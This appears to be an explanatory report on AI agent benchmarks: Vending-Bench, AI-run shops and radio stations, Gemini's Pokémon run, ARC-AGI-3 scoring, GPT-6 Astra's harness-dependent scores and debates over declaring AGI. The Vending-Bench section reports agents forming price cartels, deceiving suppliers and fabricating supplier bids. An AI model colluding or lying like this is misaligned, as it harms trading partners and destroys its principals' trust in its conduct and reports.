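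Scores have risen considerably. Earlier in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $7,204 and GPT-5.4 averaged $6,144. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182. That is about 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a person with a strong strategy could make. This estimate is a less certain standard than the measured times of human workers that METR uses for its horizons.

Because the models all run the same simulated business, large differences between their results are more likely to come from the model than from the harness. Andon Labs was surprised when Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.7 in May 2026, and first suspected a fault in its own benchmark. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, links the drop to Anthropic's disclosure that it had removed a part of training intended to develop business skills. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026)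 suggests another possibility. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with its competitors, but less than earlier models had, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen from them. An agent that doesn't lie to its suppliers may earn less. Under either explanation, the cause would be how Anthropic trained the model.

The score doesn't show whether an agent managed well or cheated successfully. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete, Petersson's team saw agents form price cartels and cite made-up lower offers from other suppliers. In July's Arena round, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (about $3,200). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, although the article seems to confuse the competitive round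 with the record that Opus 5 set alone.

A bank balance also doesn't show why an agent failed. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It adds that some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### A café and its opening hours

By 2026 Andon Labs considered real vending machines too easy and had moved on to larger businesses. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona handled everything from permit applications to stocking coffee beans. The agents at both businesses decided they needed human staff, advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired people. Both businesses were doing poorly when Petersson gave his talk.

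The café lost money for several months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which once agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. This resembles what happened with Claudius, but the model came from a different company, and recognizing that a 99% discount is a bad deal doesn't require memory of earlier weeks. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to persuade and seemed to be doing better, although the comparison is loose because Gemini had run the café during the unusual demand that followed its opening publicity. GPT-5.5 may also have been too strict. It turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free, an offer Petersson thought might have been worth accepting.

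GPT-5.5 also made the clearest reasoning mistake in any of these businesses. When the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it analysed the sales records, found no sales outside those hours and concluded that the hours were the best ones. But the café could not have sold anything at other times, because it had never been open then. The agent had retrieved the correct records, which rules out a memory failure, and the harness hadn't hidden anything from it. To find out whether people wanted coffee earlier in the morning, the agent would have had to open earlier.

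### Gemini finishes Pokémon Blue

Pokémon Blue is a Game Boy game from the 1990s in which the player explores a large map, trains creatures to fight and tries to become the champion. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that the agent finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours. Zhang modified the harness during this run as difficulties arose. A second run, using the finished harness, which Zhang left unchanged, began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours.

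*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness, which did a good deal for the model:

| Part of the harness | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Text from the game's memory | Facts about the current state of the game, partly laid over a screenshot |
| Map | The places seen so far, with unexplored areas hidden |
| Goals | Three main goals, with extra plans for exploration, the team and emergencies |
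| Summary | A shorter record that replaced the list of past actions every 100 turns |
| Guidance Gemini | A second instance of the model that criticised the play every 25 turns and looked for hallucinations |
| Path and puzzle helpers | Further instances that planned routes and solved puzzles with movable boulders |

The helpers were also Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different prompts, so when one of them found a route of 50 or occasionally 150 steps through a maze, the model had done the planning. But the harness also gave Gemini text from the game's memory, which a human player never sees. According to Google's report, Gemini had trouble using the raw pixels of the screen, so the harness had to translate the necessary information into words. Without the translation, an observer might have concluded that Gemini couldn't plan a route when it couldn't see the walls.

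Anthropic had started its own stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, in February 2025 with a simpler harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received screenshots, a basic memory and functions for pressing buttons and moving around, and it won three of the eight badges a player needs. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had not left the house where the game begins. Those two results suggest that the newer Claude was the better player. Gemini had more help, so we can't tell from these results whether Claude was worse than Gemini. Such differences in help also make these streams less useful than Vending-Bench for ranking current models.

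### The tea that wasn't in the game

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine and give it to him. In later remakes the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini's training data had evidently included material about the remakes. The agent set itself the goal of finding the tea and spent many hours looking for it.

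*Gemini 2.5* calls the general problem "context poisoning". The model writes a false statement into its goals, and the harness includes those goals in every later call. When the harness next replaces the list of actions with a summary, the model writes that summary from a context that already contains the error. The second Gemini was supposed to catch hallucinations, but it received the same context and so could repeat the error. By then there may be several copies of the false statement that seem to confirm one another, and deleting one would leave the rest.

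The error about the tea came from the model's mistaken knowledge and persisted because of the memory. For the second run, Zhang told the model to act as a player completely new to the game. According to Google's report, it is plausible that this reduced the hallucinations, which supports the view that they came from what the model had learned about other Pokémon games. The second run took half as long, even though the agent went through a difficult optional dungeon that it had skipped the first time. The instruction can't account for all of that improvement, because the harness was also complete from the start and Zhang used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

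Khan and Lipizzi's agents had the opposite problem of failing to retrieve true notes. Better search would help with that, but it would make the tea problem worse because the agent would find its false note more reliably.

### Replaying a decision from a saved point

Most of these diagnoses remain uncertain because a real business can't repeat the same day with one thing changed. Petersson describes a partial remedy, in which Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has accumulated, and continues it in simulation. The team can then run the copy many times with different models but the same memory and tools. An engineer could also keep the same model, correct one suspicious note and see whether the mistake goes away.

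Andon Labs has agents run radio stations as businesses. A listener asked one station for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches in the Second World War, and the Gemini agent played it. Andon Labs then replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

All four models started from the same history, so neither the memory nor the harness easily explains such a large difference. In some trials, Gemini played the song even after its written reasoning had mentioned the song's history and the need for care.

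## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The agents that ran shops and played Pokémon drew heavily on what their models had already learned about business and games. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of intelligence should discount such knowledge. Developers can give a machine almost any skill by programming it in or by supplying enough practice, so a skilled machine may mostly reflect their effort. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills corrects for both. In a much simplified form, a system's score on one task is

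generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from anything the system has met before. Prior knowledge is what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it took in while practising. Suppose an Estonian and a Brazilian both speak good Finnish after a year of lessons. The Brazilian has learned more efficiently, because Estonian is closely related to Finnish and gave the other student a head start.

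Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can compute them exactly. In 2024 he co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds practical tests of the idea. Its latest test is ARC-AGI-3. The test's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

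### Games without instructions

In the first two tests of the series, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize came to suspect that AI companies' models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours as ARC puzzles do, although there was no mention of colours or ARC in the prompt.

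ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 original games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The prompt says the player is in a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player needs only basic ideas about objects, space, motion and other agents.

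Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player can rewind time. Rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan several runs in which ghosts hold switches open.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Astra's two headline scores are for the semi-private set.

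### Human testing and the score for one level

ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people attempted each game, once each, without having seen it before. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped the rest.

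For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With an even number of people, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two in the middle. The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. An unfinished level scores zero. This is the version in the official scoring software, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The technical paper prints the square outside the cap, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but its text also says that a level can earn at most 115%.

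Take the fourth level of a six-level game, and suppose the human baseline is 20 actions.

- An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%.
- An agent that takes 40 actions keeps only 25% of the credit, a penalty that *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out for anyone designing an agent that explores a lot.
- An agent that takes 18 actions would get 123%, but the cap reduces this to 115%.

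Later levels count for more. The six levels in this game have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the 64% on level four contributes 0.64 × 4/21, or about 12 percentage points, to the game's score. If the agent never gets past level four, its score can't exceed (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48%, however fast it was. The final result is the average over all the games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for an hour between two moves, or try thousands of moves in its own simulation, without losing any credit.

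### Why humans score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the scores at launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester had scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's 100% means that each game can be finished by some people, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

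Even people who complete a level score less than 100% on average, because about half of them are slower than the median and the squared formula penalises them heavily, while the faster half can gain at most 15 points each. The forum user momom2 complained in *momom2's Shortform* that ARC Prize had made humans score 100% by defining the baseline that way. The complaint is fair about the slogan that humans score 100%, because that score represents a player who finishes every game as efficiently as the median of the people who completed each level, which is well above the typical tester.

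OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached 48%, and a low estimate of human ability benefits the company, but the completion rates make the figure plausible. The average might be different on the semi-private games. The technical paper says those games are much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public ones are harder. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness, which fits the paper's claim better.

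### Astra's results

At launch, the best model on ARC Prize's official leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for the model in two harnesses and at six reasoning settings, which control how much private reasoning the model does before it replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

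| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

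In the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. With reasoning set to none there, Astra scored 34 points more than it did in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. In the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helped a great deal, but Astra did better with none than with a little, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so some of the differences may be chance.

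The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Where both harnesses led to a finished game, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. (ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 for a run, and every run in the table cost more than that.)

### What each harness carries from one move to the next

Each move requires a new call to the same weights, so any difference between the harnesses comes from what they put into that call.

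In the Standard harness, the model's visible reply, including any notes it writes there, carries over to later turns, but its private reasoning does not. OpenAI's engineers examined the official harness in July and found that the model could see a record of past moves and brief notes but none of the reasoning behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A single screen takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

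The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI offers to any developer who pays to use its models. The first keeps the private reasoning from earlier calls and gives it back to the model. ARC Prize calls this reasoning "opaque" because outsiders can't read it. The second, compaction, is used instead of cutting off the beginning of a long record.

Suppose that on move 30 the model works out that a door opens only while a ghost stands on the blue switch, but replies only "move left". In the Standard harness, the next call contains the reply but not the rule, so the model has to work it out again. It would have kept the rule if it had written it in its reply. In the Provider Adapter, the next call contains the rule either way.

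Nobody has shown how much each of the two features contributes. In the bottom row of the table, the model's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with its reasoning set to none. If that setting does what its name suggests, the model had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain came from keeping a better record of the game.

### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a table that listed Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so Astra had a better harness as well as being the newer model.

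Simon Willison reported both of Astra's scores that day in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but many reports repeated only the higher one. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done this too. The article gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement in under two months.

OpenAI already knew from its July experiment how much the harness mattered. The same two settings had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it produced to about a sixth. Sol's score was still far below 99.9%. Astra's headline scores came from different games, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the large difference suggests that the harness did much more for a model that was already better at the games.

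OpenAI also chose the best of the six results. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at the maximum reasoning setting. The 1.3-point difference is trivial, and OpenAI states in its notes that it reports the highest score from any setting.

### Who should get the credit

OpenAI argues that the model has the ability but that the standard interface discards its reasoning. The company trains its models to reason privately before they act and to build on that reasoning later. ChatGPT and Codex preserve this reasoning, and discarding it puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

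ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to solve these games in the Standard harness, which provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. A common interface also allows a fair comparison between companies. This position reflects Chollet's worry about skill supplied by developers. ARC Prize argues that if a system has knowledge of a task that people lack, its score measures how clever the developers were at building that knowledge in.

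The technical paper has good evidence for this worry. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing only three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. Because a harness may help on some games and not on others, a high score achieved with a harness could easily mislead people about how general the model is.

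But the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said harnesses made for the benchmark were off limits, but general settings available to every customer were acceptable if ARC Prize reported them along with the cost. This greatly weakens the argument about developers' cleverness, but it doesn't address the claim that a general intelligence should manage its own notes.

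Astra was quite good at taking notes. In the Standard harness, which tests this ability, it developed a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One note gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, and recorded that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. This may help explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in the same harness.

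The Standard harness is a stricter test than the human one, though, because the human testers didn't have to write down everything they wanted to remember. A low score could therefore mean that a model can't work out the game, or that it works out the game but fails to record what it has learned.

The line between model and harness also depends on where a company puts its software. ARC Prize's rules in March gave models no tools, but accepted that a company might use its own tools behind the interface that customers pay for. The technical paper predicts that good general ideas from harnesses will end up behind that interface. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI had preserved Astra's reasoning automatically on its own servers, ARC Prize might have had only one score to report.

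OpenAI sells the two features along with the model, so a developer who buys access to Astra can use the same system that scored 99.9%. TNW therefore overstates the contrast when it concludes that an assembled system earned that score while the product on sale is a model. Astra scored 62.7% with a different memory. Neither score measures the weights alone, since even the Standard harness controls what input the model receives.

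### A harness with a complete log

A third harness, PRO-LONG, makes it possible to test both sides of the dispute. It was built by the same team at Duke and writes every screen, move and result to a log with no size limit. The agent can search the log by writing code, and it has an ordinary coding agent's tools for running programs and keeping files.

ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG and described what it did, but has not given a score. For each game Astra wrote its own tools, including programs that read the board, predicted the effect of a move and searched for a route to the goal. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, added another for combat when it met guards, and added a third when some of them began to patrol. A fourth program checked its predictions against what had happened. The harness supplied the log and a place to run code, but nobody at Duke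 had written a maze solver, so the credit for those tools goes to Astra.

Fox and colleagues measured the effect on older models with the public games, allowing 500 actions per game. Their comparison agent had the same coding tools but no log, so it had to decide for itself what to save. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log; the agent kept its own notes | 24.0% |
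| The log, with permission only to read it | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all tools | 41.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 17 points higher with the complete log than with its own notes. OpenAI's side of the dispute can cite this result, because the model could clearly work out more games when the harness kept the full record. In another test, the researchers wiped the agent's files after every call. Its score fell by about four points without the log and hardly changed with it.

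The same result also supports ARC Prize's position. The agent without a log could have written a short program to save every screen, which is all that PRO-LONG does. It spent 59% of its tool calls on managing its files and still did much worse. That model was weak at deciding what to keep, and the harness compensated for this.

The table also shows that a complete log from the harness isn't enough, because the model still has to understand it. An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with a full set of tools but no log. Most of the gain came when GPT-5.5 could analyse the log with Python. In one game, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, the agent wrote a simulation and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five attempts, against an average of 34.2% without the log.

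These results don't show how a model would do on unfamiliar games without help. Fox's team used the public games, and two of the models it tested were released after those games. Scores on the public set can also get very high with enough effort. In PRO-LONG, Claude Fable 5 reached 94.6% with one attempt at each game and a limit of 2,000 actions. Fox and colleagues report that a rival harness, *Schema* (2026), reached 99.0% by keeping the better of up to two attempts.

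OpenAI has added similar features to Codex, its coding agent. When Astra's context window fills up in Codex, it can keep notes and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. If such features become normal, a test that withholds them will be a weaker measure of what agents can do at work, though it will still measure how well a model chooses what to keep in its notes.

### Human parity without AGI

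In the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed people in action efficiency. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. It now finds that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

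ARC Prize nevertheless says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for such a claim was lacking. ARC Prize's main reason is the narrow range of the games. They are deterministic, which means the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent can test a rule once and rely on it. Each game also has a fixed goal, and reaching it moves the player to the next level. The agent at Andon Labs' café got no such signal that the opening hours were wrong.

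NetHack, an old dungeon exploration game, gives some idea of what happens when these conditions change. Each dungeon is different, death is permanent, and winning can take tens of thousands of actions. Fox and colleagues report that the best of Astra's five published attempts scored 20.6%, on a scale based on how often people who got equally far went on to win. That agent received only the last 16 observations and had no tools, so this result may also understate what Astra could do with a better memory. Over five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% when it could search the log of its earlier games through PRO-LONG, and 13.5% when it had no log.

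Action efficiency is also only one kind of efficiency. The technical paper lists data, time, computing power and risk as other resources a learner might save, and calls its choice to count only actions opinionated. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. A person was therefore far cheaper, although falling prices could change that even if the model learned no better.

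Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge, which ARC Prize tries to equalize by inventing games that neither people nor models have seen. This equalizes knowledge of the specific games but not general skill at solving such puzzles. The public games had been available for more than five months when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI says that its two harness settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but it's unclear how much practice the model had with similar games in training. If it had a lot, its few moves on a new game would reflect less efficient learning than they seem to.

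### Whether ARC Prize moved the standard

Some of ARC Prize's earlier statements suggested that a result like Astra's would be enough to declare AGI. Its 2025 preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, said that people could declare the arrival of AGI once an artificial system matched human learning efficiency. The report on human testing opened with a similar line, then called its data the "receipt" for the claim that AGI didn't exist yet.

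In September, ARC Prize wrote that it had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper contains that phrase, though ARC Prize may have used it elsewhere. The paper does say that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves. Under the paper's definitions, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 by matching human action efficiency on the private games, while AGI requires equal efficiency at any skill a person can learn.

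On that definition, ARC Prize hasn't changed the standard by refusing to call Astra AGI. A system that fails at games ordinary people can learn lacks some human ability, but succeeding at 55 of them leaves most human skills untested. The same is true under Morris and colleagues' scheme. ARC Prize can still be criticised for publicising the benchmark as a measure of human-like learning in general while models were failing it, and stressing its limited scope only after one succeeded.

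ARC Prize's rule changes made high scores easier to achieve. In April it replaced the second-best human player with the median as the baseline for each level, and raised the cap from 100% to 115%. It estimated that these two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores. The larger change concerned harnesses. In March, the official leaderboard was to use none, but ARC Prize now reports the Provider Adapter's results beside those from the Standard harness. Under the original rules, Astra's score would probably have been close to 62.7%.

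## OpenAI's "AGI era" and its own definition of AGI

ARC Prize wouldn't call Astra AGI based on its game scores, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man compared Astra with the definition in OpenAI's own Charter, which concerns economically valuable work.

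### What Brockman said at the launch

Brockman's remarks at the briefing ranged from cautious to confident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reasonable to call Astra the first model of that era. He also said that in a few years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he ended the briefing with the phrase quoted in the headline.

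StudioMeyer, a company blog, gives the fullest version of Greg Brockman's reply to a reporter who asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said that no contract depended on the term any more and that it had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept". He called AGI gray and fuzzy, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as leaving readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI.

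OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal declaration of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's official account posted benchmark results without using the term. Headlines saying that OpenAI had announced AGI were therefore reporting its president's personal opinion.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. On 6 September OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman reposted the essay and called it important. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI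 claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that safety concerns had forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. For OpenAI's claim about AGI, the article cited Brockman's remarks at the launch.

Brockman has an obvious interest in the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion ahead of a planned stock market listing. OpenAI would find it easier to sell its shares and products if people believed it had built AGI.

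His remarks from the spring give a better idea of what he means by AGI. R&D World reports that he considered himself "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly and with surprising failures. This explains why he emphasized Astra's "computer use", in which the model reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he describes the previous two years as a connector era. Engineers had to write a separate link between the AI and each program, and the AI could not use software that lacked a suitable interface. A model that can reliably use any program through its screen could take on many new kinds of work at once.

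### Huang's two announcements

Huang's post of 6 September offered only the release of Astra as evidence and did not define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited the model's training to more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised 400,000 more. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's campus there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Crusoe was raising about $3 billion.

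This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed to him a definition of AGI as an AI that could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to Geo News (2026). TechSpot says he cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw. He said an agent might create an app that became popular, was briefly worth a billion dollars and then faded away, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

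Huang's app was hypothetical. Even a real one would be weak evidence without a count of the failures, because if a million agents each release an app, one may succeed by luck. Fridman's definition also requires an AI that can run a company, and an app that quickly fades doesn't show much about that ability. One successful app would count for even less under OpenAI's Charter, because one product is a tiny part of the economy's work. Building and managing a large company is also economically valuable work, and by Huang's own account people were still far better at it.

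### What would satisfy the Charter

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans that meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and which tools and memory they could use. The Charter's definition is slightly more specific. It refers to systems, not models, so an agent's harness and notes count as long as nobody has to operate them.

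To show that a system is highly autonomous, someone would have to let it do real jobs for weeks and record every time a person intervened to correct it, approve a step or rescue it. The Charter sets no limit on these interventions, but it's fair to compare the system with a skilled employee in the same job. If it needs much more supervision than the employee does, it isn't highly autonomous. In Business Standard's view, Astra comes closer to meeting this condition than any earlier OpenAI model, since it can fill out forms, build a website or troubleshoot software largely by itself once it has a goal.

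Other assessments are less favourable. The research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of AGI, but concedes that the model learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. Diario TI's report *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* adds that Forrester's category assumes that the system is closely supervised. A system that needs close supervision could therefore meet Forrester's standard but not the Charter's.

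Brockman says that people must keep oversight and control of AI forever. If OpenAI follows that principle, its customers may never give a system as much freedom as it could handle. Ordinary use then wouldn't show what the system can do unsupervised, so a tester would have to find out. Morris and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from how much autonomy its users allow it.

The natural way to test whether a system can "outperform humans" is a blind comparison. The system and people who do the job for a living would complete the same assignments, and judges who didn't know who had done the work would choose the better result. Equal quality isn't enough, although a firm might reasonably say that an agent outperforms its staff if it does equally good work faster or at lower cost. The comparison would also have to include rare disasters, because a bookkeeping agent that is slightly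 better than a person on 99 days but pays a fraudster on the hundredth hasn't outperformed that person overall.

"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part to test. "Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of all jobs, working hours or wages. Unlike Morris and colleagues, the Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so nursing, building and driving all count. Johnson objects that wages, regulation and institutions determine what is economically valuable, and that the phrase leaves out care and ethical judgment when nobody pays for them. She asks why economic value should set the standard for general intelligence at all.

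Automation changes what work is worth. Firms and observatories once employed people called computers to do arithmetic. Machines took over the occupation, and arithmetic became so cheap that it now accounts for almost none of what anyone earns. If an AI system took over half of today's work, that work would soon be worth much less than half of the total, and the system might no longer seem to meet the definition. To avoid this, a tester would need to choose a year in advance, sample that year's work in proportion to what employers paid for it, and test the system on the sample.

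### Five measures of agents' work

No published test does this, but several measure part of it.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed, including games, architectural designs, animations and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours. Agents received the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The most common fault was poor quality, and many submissions were incomplete. These results are almost a year older than Astra, so they provide an early baseline for agents but don't establish what Astra can do.

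OpenAI introduced its own measure, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task took about seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, an automatically compiled page, lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a predecessor of Astra.

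GDPval comes closest to the Charter's wording, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left it out of Astra's launch materials. The omission is strange, given that the company's president talked about AGI at the launch. The reason may be innocent, because GPT-5.5 already won or tied five times out of six, which left little room to show an improvement. But a win-or-tie score doesn't establish that a system outperforms people, because it includes ties. GDPval also favours the AI by providing the necessary files and a clear task description, which employees often have to work out for themselves.

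OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. In the original OSWorld, from 2024, the agent used ordinary programs on a virtual computer, and a script then checked whether the files and settings matched what the task required. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. The other two tests are Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and AutomationBench, which requires an agent to carry out a multi-step workflow. Vellum, a software company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam.

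| Test | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| GDPval | Professional documents and other files | 84.9% won or tied (GPT-5.5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% (Astra) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% (Astra) |
| AutomationBench | Workflows of several steps | 41.4% (Astra) |

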